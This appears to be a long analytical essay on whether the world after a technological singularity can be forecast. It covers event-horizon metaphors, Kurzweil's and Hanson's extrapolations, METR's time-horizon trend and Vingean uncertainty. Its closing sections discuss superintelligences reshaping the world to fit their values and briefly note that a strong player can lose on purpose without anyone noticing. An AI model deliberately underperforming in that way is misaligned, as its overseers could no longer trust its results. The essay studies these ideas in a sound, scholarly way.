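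Kurzweil (2006) was most explicit in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, his answer to Kelly's essay. He said that the metaphor refers to the event horizon and not to a point of infinity. He added that we can make meaningful statements about the world after the Singularity, just as we can infer what it is like inside a horizon even though we can't see in. He also said that it is difficult to see past the horizon because of the density there, which is wrong, as the dust cloud shows. Light can't get out because of the geometry of space and time. The mistake does not affect his point about inference.

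By Kurzweil's own account, his Singularity is a horizon. The short post *The event horizon is near* suggests that "event horizon" might be a better name, because something actually infinite happens at a singularity, while a horizon is a surface beyond which one can never know anything. But Kurzweil thought people could know something about what lies beyond the horizon.

By 2025 the image had acquired another meaning. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) with the sentence "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) took him to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman was more cautious later in the post. He called researchers' use of AI tools to build better AI systems "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help.

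Altman seems to have meant a point of no return. He cannot have meant a limit on what anyone can foresee, because his post is full of forecasts. He expected systems that can produce novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027. He thought that in the 2030s intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant, and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Although he wrote that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, he also wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit", which is hard to reconcile with a limit on foresight.

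### How far the likeness holds

An event horizon is a poor comparison if it is meant to show that the future is unknowable. It stops signals from getting out, but people outside can still work out what happens inside, because general relativity covers the whole interior up to the singularity. Physicists can calculate that a traveller inside will never get back out, that tidal forces will eventually tear the traveller apart, and how long this can take at most. This contradicts Kelly's claim that nothing whatever can be known about an object's future once it has crossed the horizon.

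The horizon does prevent a physicist who stays outside from checking the calculation, because no report from the traveller will ever arrive. The physicist has to rely on how well general relativity has done elsewhere. We have no theory of superintelligent societies that has passed similar tests, but anyone who lives long enough can see whether a forecast about a technological singularity was right.

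Kurzweil argued that seeing past a black hole's horizon could be difficult rather than impossible, because black holes give off a faint glow called Hawking radiation, which may carry coded information about the interior. Even if he is right about the radiation, forecasters have no similar signal from the world of 2100 to study.

No signal reaches us from any future, including tomorrow, so a barrier to signals, like a black hole's horizon, cannot explain why we can predict some of the future but not the rest. A meteorologist forecasts tomorrow's rain by measuring today's air and applying a model of how air moves. If forecasting fails beyond some point, it must be because the present holds too little information or because nobody has a model that still applies.

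The singularity at the centre of a black hole, which Vinge chose as his image in 1983, suits his argument better than the horizons that Kurzweil and Altman put in its place, because general relativity breaks down there. Yet even the singularity does not fully match his claim that the future is unknowable. When general relativity gives infinite values, physicists conclude that they need a better theory and look for one, whereas Vinge's strongest statements imply that no theory within human reach would help. He based this on the gap between human and superhuman minds, and nothing about black holes makes that reason stronger or weaker.

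Anyone who claims to have crossed a horizon faces a different problem, because a person falling into a large enough black hole feels nothing special at the horizon. *The event horizon is near* assumes that the gravitational gradient rips apart anyone who gets near the horizon, which is true of a black hole with the mass of the Sun. But the gradient at the horizon gets weaker as the mass increases, and at a billion solar masses it would be far too weak to notice.

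Better instruments would not help the person find the horizon either. An event horizon is the boundary of the region from which light will never reach a distant observer, so its position depends on everything that happens later. Imagine somebody floating in empty space while a huge spherical shell of matter collapses toward them from all sides. The shell's gravity cancels out inside it, so any measurement of gravity near the person is the same as before. After a certain moment, a flash of light sent from the centre will not reach the shell until the shell has shrunk inside its own Schwarzschild radius, and the light will never escape. The person is then behind an event horizon, although nothing has happened to them yet. If the shell were going to stop collapsing in time, there would be no horizon.

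Altman's sentence has the same difficulty if we take the image seriously. Whether humanity was past the event horizon in June 2025 would depend on what people and machines did afterwards, including whether anyone stopped the process. Evidence that AI was helping researchers build better AI could show that some feedback had begun, but not that it would continue to superintelligence. General relativity explains why no force can stop a traveller inside a black hole from reaching the centre. No comparable theory explains why people could not halt or slow AI development, so the phrase suggests an inevitability that Altman's post does not establish.

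An outside observer can measure a black hole's mass, electric charge and spin. Mass and spin affect the orbits of passing objects, and charge does too if those objects are charged. Almost all other information is lost, so the observer cannot tell, for example, whether the black hole formed from matter, antimatter or only radiation. If the comparison holds, we should expect to know a few large-scale quantities about a world after superintelligence and hardly any details.

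The match is loose because the observer measures a black hole that exists now, while a forecaster has no such object to measure. The nearest equivalent would be physical limits known in advance. Superintelligent machines would presumably still need energy and give off heat, and they couldn't send messages faster than light. Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability makes an exception for such knowledge. How much more people can predict depends on facts about minds and societies, which can't be learned from a black hole's mass, charge and spin.

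### A horizon that moves with the observer

Chislenko's "Concept Horizon" is a different sort of horizon, one that depends on the observer. He no longer expected a single moment when development would speed up infinitely or break off unpredictably. People can reach his horizon at many different points, and they can never pin down its position.

The limit of foresight is much more like the horizon at sea than the horizon of a black hole. A sailor whose eyes are two metres above the water sees about five kilometres, and someone thirty metres up the mast sees nearly twenty. After sailing five kilometres, the sailor can see water that was hidden before, but the horizon is still five kilometres away. No one crosses this horizon, and nothing is permanently behind it. If foresight works like this, a person in 2026 may be unable to say anything useful about 2060, but a person in 2050 may be able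 to, and neither would arrive at a date where prediction stops.

Hanson thought even this image was too sharp. He wrote in 1998 that he saw no horizon blocking the view, and that our vision of the future just fades into a fog of possibilities, as it always has. Unlike a single horizon at one distance, fog fits the evidence that some things are easier to predict than others, because large objects stay visible through it from farther away than small ones.

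Kelly's essay bases an argument for a moving horizon on the shape of an exponential curve. Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years, and you plot a century of its growth on a chart ten centimetres high. The line rises from five centimetres to ten in the last decade, but barely leaves the bottom in the first fifty years, so growth seems about to go vertical. If you extend the chart by fifty years and shrink it to fit the same page, the point that was at the top is now about three millimetres from the bottom, and the steep part is at the new right-hand edge.

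The same thing happens wherever the chart ends. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing such a graph in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was happening right then. Kelly called the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". The argument works only for exponential growth, because a hyperbolic curve reaches its singularity at a fixed date, which gets closer as time passes.

Kurzweil agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but he denied that this makes the change an illusion. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The network's later growth from 10 million to 80 million followed the same curve but had far larger consequences. He concluded that smooth growth can reach a level that transforms the world.

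I think Kurzweil's reply succeeds against the stronger part of Kelly's conclusion. Kelly is right that the steep part of the curve is no evidence for a date, because a chart can't show where the important level is. But the level may still exist. If machines one day do AI research better than people, that will happen on a particular date however anyone draws the chart, and the date won't recede as people approach it. A moving horizon describes steady growth well, but it doesn't rule out a fixed threshold such as the arrival of smarter-than-human minds.

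Kelly had a second reason for saying that nobody would notice a singularity. He thought that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it, and that it looks like a break only to those on the other side. He illustrated this with a joke about cavemen around a fire, one of whom announces that they are all talking, using words, while the others have no idea what he means. The example is weak evidence because language probably developed over many generations, whereas people who lived through the arrival of railways could see that something large was going on. Whether people can see a transition from inside seems to depend on how long it takes compared with a human life.

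Altman's post contains both a fixed horizon and a moving one. Near the end, he wrote that technological progress is one smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", which is almost exactly Kelly's point. But if the curve looks the same from every point on it, its shape gives no reason to say that we passed a horizon in 2025. Altman would need some other marker, such as the beginning of self-improvement.

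The AI researcher Marcus Hutter described a horizon that depends on which society the observer belongs to. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hutter on Singularity*, he imagined an "inward explosion", in which a fixed amount of matter is turned into increasingly efficient computers that run a virtual society. Insiders would see a society much like others, which progresses or at least changes. It would soon move too fast for outsiders to comprehend, and the two groups could no longer have intelligent exchanges.

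If the insiders live a million times faster than people outside, a year of their lives takes about 32 seconds of outside time. An outsider who takes a minute to type a question keeps them waiting for nearly two years. If the outsider then sleeps for eight hours before replying to the answer, about 900 years pass inside.

Hutter's account is the closest of the observer-relative accounts to a black hole, because two groups exist side by side and lose contact. But a distant observer sees a clock slow down as it falls toward a black hole, whereas Hutter's outsiders would see the clocks inside run faster and faster. Another difference is that signals would keep coming out. The outsiders could record them and study a small sample at their own pace, although they would keep falling further behind. They could still weigh the computers and measure the heat coming off them.

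## The case that trend lines can date the change

People who extend trend lines think they can estimate when smarter-than-human machines will arrive. They pick a quantity that has changed steadily, decide what level matters, and calculate when the trend will reach it. Kurzweil used the price of computing, and Hanson used the output of the world economy. More recently, forecasters have used the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which the research organisation METR measures.

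### Why totals can be easier to predict than inventions

Extrapolators can accept Popper's point that nobody can describe a discovery before somebody makes it, because they don't need to know what the discovery will be. A life insurer doesn't know which customers will die next year but can predict fairly well how many will. Similarly, thousands of engineers are trying to make computers cheaper. Most of their ideas fail, and nobody knows which ones will work, but the total improvement can still be steady.

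The history of computing supports this. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil wrote that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The improvement continued through both world wars and the Great Depression, and as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

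Exponential growth also makes some mistakes matter less to the predicted date. Suppose a forecaster underestimates the computing power a machine needs to match a person by a factor of a thousand. Making up the difference takes about ten doublings, so if computing power doubles every year, the forecast is only about ten years too early.

The comparison with insurance is imperfect, though, because insurers rely on people dying more or less independently, and an epidemic can ruin their forecasts. Progress in computing depends on things that affect every engineer at once, such as how much investors will spend and how small a transistor can get. A trend that survives many separate failures can still end when one of these shared conditions changes.

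Kurzweil's figures also show that the doubling time changed. Someone in 1950 who assumed it would stay at three years would have expected computers to become about 40 times as cost-effective by 1966, but the actual increase was about 256 times.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil tried to explain why the curve bends upward. In Sandberg's summary, an evolutionary process uses the methods it developed at one stage to produce the next, so progress speeds up. As the process becomes more cost-effective, more resources go into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and engineers then switch to another. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and applies the same law to both.

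The mathematics is simple. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

This is ordinary exponential growth. To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil adds resources that also grow exponentially, at a rate c. Then dW/dt = abe^(ct)W, and the solution is

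W(t) = W₀ exp[(ab/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

W stays finite at every date. The weakest assumption is that twice the computing power always produces new knowledge twice as fast. If discoveries get harder to make as people use up the easy ones, growth will be slower.

Kurzweil applies the law to many measures. In a transcript from the Computer History Museum (2013), he mentions the instructions per second and bits of memory that a dollar buys, and the number of DNA base pairs sequenced each year. His dates for the singularity depend on one of these measures, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys.

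He connects this to intelligence by estimating how much the brain calculates. In a talk for the website Edge, he said that the brain's hundred trillion connections compute at the same time, performing 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second in total. That is 200 per connection. He often rounds the total to 10¹⁶. For several billion people, it is roughly 10²⁶.

The earlier of Kurzweil's two famous dates is 2029. His book says a machine will be able to pass a Turing test by then, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. A machine passes if judges cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. He also forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020 and that computers would be able to simulate the whole brain by 2025, according to the German computer magazine Computerwoche.

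A computer as powerful as a brain still needs software, so Kurzweil's 2029 date depends on a separate forecast about neuroscience and programming as well as the hardware curve. He expected engineers to get much of the software by studying how the brain works, but he acknowledged in the Edge talk that the software was more controversial than the hardware.

The later date, 2045, depends more directly on the curve. AI Impacts reconstructed the argument from the book, and it runs roughly as follows:

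1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. By then people will spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
3. So each year they will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as much as all living human brains can do.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶.
5. If people still spend a trillion dollars a year, each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

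*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, quotes Kurzweil's prediction that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the machines they have created. Kurzweil called this the Singularity.

The choice of a billion as the multiple does not follow from the curve. According to step 3, machines match all human brains in the early 2030s, so someone who thought a thousandfold lead was enough would choose a date several years before 2045.

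The argument also requires computing to improve much faster than it did when Kurzweil was writing. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings, which must each take only about five months to fit between 2032 and 2045. At one doubling a year, the date would be about 2062. Computerwoche gives a more generous starting point, with $1,000 buying a thousand times the brain's power in 2030. That leaves 23 doublings, which would take until 2053 at one a year. The 2045 date therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the doubling time will keep shrinking.

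Kurzweil's dates have been fairly stable. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil* (2004), lists the dates from his 2001 essay, in which $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049. The dates in his 2005 book are only a few years earlier.

### Who chooses the milestones

Kurzweil supports the law with computer prices and with charts of history. Each point on the history charts is an event, such as the origin of life or the invention of writing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next one to follow, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink toward the present.

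One objection is that people choose the events, and they know far more about recent history. A list might include the telephone, antibiotics and the Internet but nothing from the century around 50,000 BC. Such a list would show acceleration even if important events had always happened at a steady rate.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis is closely associated with this objection, partly because he compiled some of the data himself. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected thirteen sets of milestones from the big bang to the present and combined them into what he called canonical milestones. *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that twelve of the sets came from other sources and the thirteenth from Modis.

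In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists of major events on one chart, including lists from an encyclopaedia and a natural history museum. The lists differed on particular events but showed the same trend. This is a good answer to the charge that one person picked events to suit a theory. It is a much weaker answer to the problem that recent events are better remembered, because all the compilers knew more about recent times and many had read the same books, and averaging their lists leaves any bias they share.

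Modis also showed that the same milestones can support opposite forecasts. He fitted both an exponential curve and an S-shaped logistic curve to them. He kept the logistic because of its fit and what he called common sense, and concluded that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would. In an update twenty years later, he noted that he had seen none of the new milestones that the exponential put in 2008, 2015 and 2018. The logistic put the next one around 2033.

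Modis's own dates also depend on which events he chooses. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) uses a list of fourteen milestones since people first controlled fire, and now counts AI as the latest, about as important as the Internet. The predicted date of the next milestone moved to 2050–2052. A critic could reasonably ask why AI belongs on the list when none of the candidates for 2015 or 2018 did.

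The milestone objection weakens Kurzweil's claim that the law of accelerating returns holds across all of history more than it weakens his date of 2045. He based the date on the price of computing, which researchers can measure without deciding whether writing was more important than the wheel.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry) to estimates of world output, which don't depend on a list of inventions. Hanson started from the estimates of the economic historian Brad De Long. For most of history people lived near subsistence, so De Long could estimate output from population. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones based partly on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points over two million years.

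He first added exponential curves together. Four of them fitted well, but one had a doubling time of 58 years and no obvious meaning. It seemed to be there only to make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough. In the version he preferred, Hanson combined an old mode x and a new mode y with a formula that lets the transition be sudden or slow:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the economy switch more abruptly to the faster mode, and a value close to 0 makes the transition very slow. Hanson's estimates were 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggested that farming competed with hunting for land and workers, while farming and industry helped each other.

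| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these factors, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's example, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC until 2040. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2006), a popular version of the argument, predicts a new mode within about seventy years, with a doubling time of 7 to 16 days.

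Hanson also suggested why modes might follow one another like this. Some ways of growing may be possible only once an economy is large, dense or technologically advanced enough. The economy then grows steadily until it reaches that point and can switch. This gives some grounds for expecting another mode without assuming which invention will start it.

The date is much less certain than the speed. Hanson assumed that industry would multiply output by about as much as an earlier mode of growth had before a new mode replaced it. Using hunting as the guide gave 1976 and using farming gave 1996, both of which had already passed. Using the growth of animal brains gave 2072. When he measured growth slightly differently, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120. He had no strong reason to prefer one method.

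Hanson also tested the models by giving them only the data up to 1900. The model with four added exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth. It estimated industry's doubling time almost perfectly but put the start of industry's dominance at about 2060 rather than 2020. He concluded that these models seem less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

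The 6.3-year doubling time is an estimate of the rate that growth is approaching. Hanson noted that output was doubling about every fifteen years because the economy was still in the middle of a slow transition. At the transition's halfway point in 2020, his formula implies growth of about 5.5% a year. World output grew at roughly 3 to 4% a year in the decade before the 2020 pandemic, so the economy seems to be behind the model's schedule.

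The main problem is that there have been few transitions. Hanson's estimate of the next growth rate uses three ratios, and one of them compares brain size with economic output, which he admitted are not directly comparable. Three similar numbers could easily be a coincidence. The data for the distant past are also very poor. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* pointed out that any curve fits the data if a forecaster doesn't specify how large the errors can be and how they behave.

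Hanson seems to have become more cautious. In the May 2000 version, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In a later text, which *A note on historical economic growth* quotes, he wrote "could see" instead, and in the abstract he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

### METR's time horizon

METR tries to measure directly what machines can do by comparing AI systems with people on the same tasks. Computer prices and economic output do not measure this directly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

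METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI system try each task six times. The horizon h comes from a curve of this form, where p is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t:

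ln[p/(1 − p)] = b(log h − log t)

When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is one half. The number b measures how quickly the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours. It usually finishes much faster than a person would.

The original paper gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the best systems' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR) warns that measurements above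 16 hours are unreliable with METR's task suite.

The warning follows from METR's method, which needs plenty of tasks that a system fails in order to find the task length at which it fails half the time. The suite had few long tasks, and Cotra, who works at METR, adds that people often had to guess how long those would take. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for that length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

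METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the systems did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked the systems to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

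### From sixteen hours to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. The table shows how long this takes at four doubling times, counting from METR's May 2026 measurement.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's estimate in January 2026 for systems since 2024 | 1.7 years | January 2028 |
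| 110 days | Tenfold growth a year | 2.1 years | June 2028 |
| About 122 days | Doubling every four months | 2.3 years | September 2028 |
| 207 days | Close to METR's original seven months, for systems since 2019 | 4 years | April 2030 |

Every row has the same starting point and type of curve, so the gap of more than two years comes entirely from the growth rate. That rate depends largely on which years the forecaster includes.

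A short window may be a better guide to the next systems than a long one, because developers now train systems differently than they did in 2019. But a short window can also make a temporary burst look like a lasting trend. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, which gives the tenfold figure, predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and cannot do so as quickly once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets.

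In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon somewhat below 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought that progress might have sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March she considered this much too conservative.

The type of curve is uncertain too. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. That is a fair reason not to forecast a particular slowdown, but the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so a good fit so far does not rule out a slowdown.

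Mistakes in the horizons themselves matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of that size is about 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by three and a half months at the fast rate and eight months at the slow one. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that might matter more because it could make the doubling time itself wrong.

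More seriously, the doublings may not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the period when systems passed through the easy range may overstate how fast their abilities grew. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that test scores can show which system is better but not how much better. If so, the shape of a curve depends partly on the choice of units.

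There is also a large gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon for this work at around two to four hours, well below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured in May. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses such data to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

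Naam is right about the level of the time horizon, but the evidence on its growth rate is more mixed. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the horizon at a 23% success rate at least doubled in seven months. This is consistent with METR's slower trend and does not rule out the faster one. Naam's claim of slow growth is about the horizon at an 80% success rate, where progress may well be slower.

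Even a correct date for the 2,000-hour horizon would leave most of the question open. A system with that horizon could complete, about half the time, a well-defined software task that would take a newcomer to the project a year. METR warns that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and that horizons differ greatly between fields. The trend line does not show whether such a system could choose a good research problem, or whether companies would trust it with one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR found AI tools were speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI tools do speed up research, the horizon may stop doubling at its old rate before it reaches 2,000 hours. A forecaster who correctly picked January 2028 would also need some other argument to predict what people, companies and governments would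 do afterward.

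## The case that outcomes can be predicted when actions cannot

A forecaster who knew when smarter-than-human machines would arrive still wouldn't know what they would do. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky set out the Deep Blue argument that nobody can predict a stronger player's moves without being as strong as that player. Critics of the unknowability claim mostly accept this, but they reply that a forecaster often doesn't need to predict the moves, because the result of a game can be much easier to predict.

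### Who wins

The rating system that Arpad Elo designed for chess puts numbers on this reply. If D is the gap between two players' ratings, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
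| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

About 800 rating points separate a good club chess player from a world champion. A spectator who has just learned the rules couldn't choose a decent move for either of them. But the spectator can look up the ratings and expect the champion to score about 99 points in 100 games, while someone without the ratings would have to guess 50.

As the gap in skill between two players widens, it becomes easier to predict who will win, even though the stronger player's moves become harder for the weaker one to predict. Kasparov and Deep Blue were close to equal. He won their first match in 1996 by 4–2 and lost the second in 1997 by 3½–2½, and nobody had good grounds for predicting either result confidently. A beginner playing Deep Blue would have understood far less of its play than Kasparov did, but would have had no doubt about who would win.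 Vinge's goldfish comparison is misleading on this point because it treats a wider gap between minds as a reason to expect more ignorance about everything.

A person can predict the result of a chess game better than the moves that lead to it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose that on every turn you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. You then expect the same from both programs on any single turn, but you expect very different games.

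Suppose your probabilities always give a total of 10% to moves that would be serious mistakes, because you can't reliably tell them from good ones. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue's chance of making no serious mistakes is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Deep Blue will avoid nearly all such mistakes because it searches for moves that win.

You should also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which program makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than you could see, and you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably drawn a bad one by chance. The difference is that you know Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, and the probabilities for individual moves don't include this knowledge.

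Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less confident about a program's exact actions and more confident about where they will lead. According to Arbital, this contradicts the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

### What the forecaster has to know

In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict a single turn, and you would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. To make this prediction, you have to know that the friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the streets.

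A reader of the essay objected that this is unremarkable. A thermostat set to 20°C lets you predict a room's temperature for months, even though you can't predict when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The objection seems right, and it makes the principle less mysterious. The prediction works because something keeps correcting the outcome towards a target. It fails if the boiler is too weak for the winter, or if somebody has secretly set the target to 12°C.

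The most important condition is therefore that the forecaster knows the goal. Suppose the world champion plays a game against her young niece and wants the child to win. The rating formula gives the champion an expected score of nearly 1, but she scores 0. Her skill makes that result more certain, because a champion can lose on purpose without anyone noticing.

Ability also has to be large relative to the obstacles it faces. The essay *Playing in the dark* describes the "Whiz Kids", the young analysts whom Robert McNamara brought into the US Defense Department before and during the Vietnam War. They reasoned carefully at every step, and the outcome was a catastrophe. Their failure is weak evidence about minds far beyond ours, because their human opponents had similar ability. It is better evidence about a world with several rival superintelligences, since two equally strong players with opposite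 goals each have an expected score of 0.50, however able they are.

Someone forecasting the result of a chess game knows a good deal that someone forecasting the world after a singularity would not. The rules are fixed, there are three possible results, everyone knows what the players want, and the ratings come from games they have already played. No superintelligence has a comparable record. To apply the principle to one, a forecaster has to get the missing knowledge from other sources, and writers have suggested several.

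### Limits that apply to any mind

In the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised, Nielsen counted ruling out even a few futures as a start on prediction, and he proposed looking first at what no technology can do. One of his examples is the speed of light. After Einstein published special relativity in 1905, physicists realised that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. They have other reasons to reject such signals too, so a superintelligence very probably can't send them. So nothing that leaves Earth this century can reach the centre of our galaxy, some 26,000 light years away, before about the year 28,000. We can forecast this confidently even though that year is far later than any date proposed for a singularity.

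Another example is the 1982 discovery that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine turns state A into two copies, AA, and state B into BB. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must turn the combination A + B into AA + BB. But two copies of A + B would be (A + B)(A + B), which is AA + AB + BA + BB. These are different, so no machine can copy every state. Nielsen pointed out that the proof used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. People can therefore learn about the limits of distant technology by working out the consequences of physics they already know.

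Nielsen took a third example, called Succinct Circuit Value, from computer science. The task is to find the output of a huge circuit of simple logic gates, given only a compact recipe for building it. A recipe of a few pages can describe a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) gates. A computer that worked through a billion billion gates a second would need about 40,000 years. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary algorithm solves this problem efficiently in every case. Nielsen wrote that the proof also covers quantum computers. That seems to go further than the known results, although most experts would expect quantum computers to be unable to solve the problem efficiently too.

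Chaos limits what any mind can foresee. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that a small uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom has become as wide as a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than that, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict its path beyond about 12 bounces. It could perhaps still predict the statistics of many games, as AI Impacts notes of chaotic motion in general. It could also influence where the ball goes by tilting the table, since being unable to predict a system doesn't necessarily prevent someone from controlling it.

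These limits refute the claim that nothing at all can be known, but they leave a great deal open. A world without people and a world in which everyone lives for a thousand years are both consistent with the speed-of-light limit. Nielsen conceded that the constraints he had listed were arguably not the interesting ones, and he wasn't sure that anybody could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

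Nielsen also thought it far from certain that superintelligent machines would shape the whole world, as Vinge had assumed. He remarked that Richard Feynman, despite his intelligence, never ran for President. People and bacteria could each be called the dominant form of life on Earth, because they mostly occupy different niches. If the machines occupied a niche that people don't use, large parts of human life would stay about as predictable as they are now. Whether this is plausible depends on the machines' goals.

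### What the makers value

In the same discussion, Bostrom thought a forecaster might be able to work that out. He reasoned that people can influence what the first superintelligence values, because they will create it or turn themselves into it. Its technology will then give it great power to make the world fit those values. So a forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, and find the state of the world that best satisfies each of those values. Bostrom called these states attractors. He expected that once events were on track towards an attractor, they would continue until they reached it, and he named this the track hypothesis.

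If the track hypothesis is true, it provides an agreed list of outcomes, which forecasts about superintelligence usually lack. Someone who found ten plausible values could start by assigning a 10% probability to each of the ten corresponding end states, then adjust the probabilities after studying who was building the machines.

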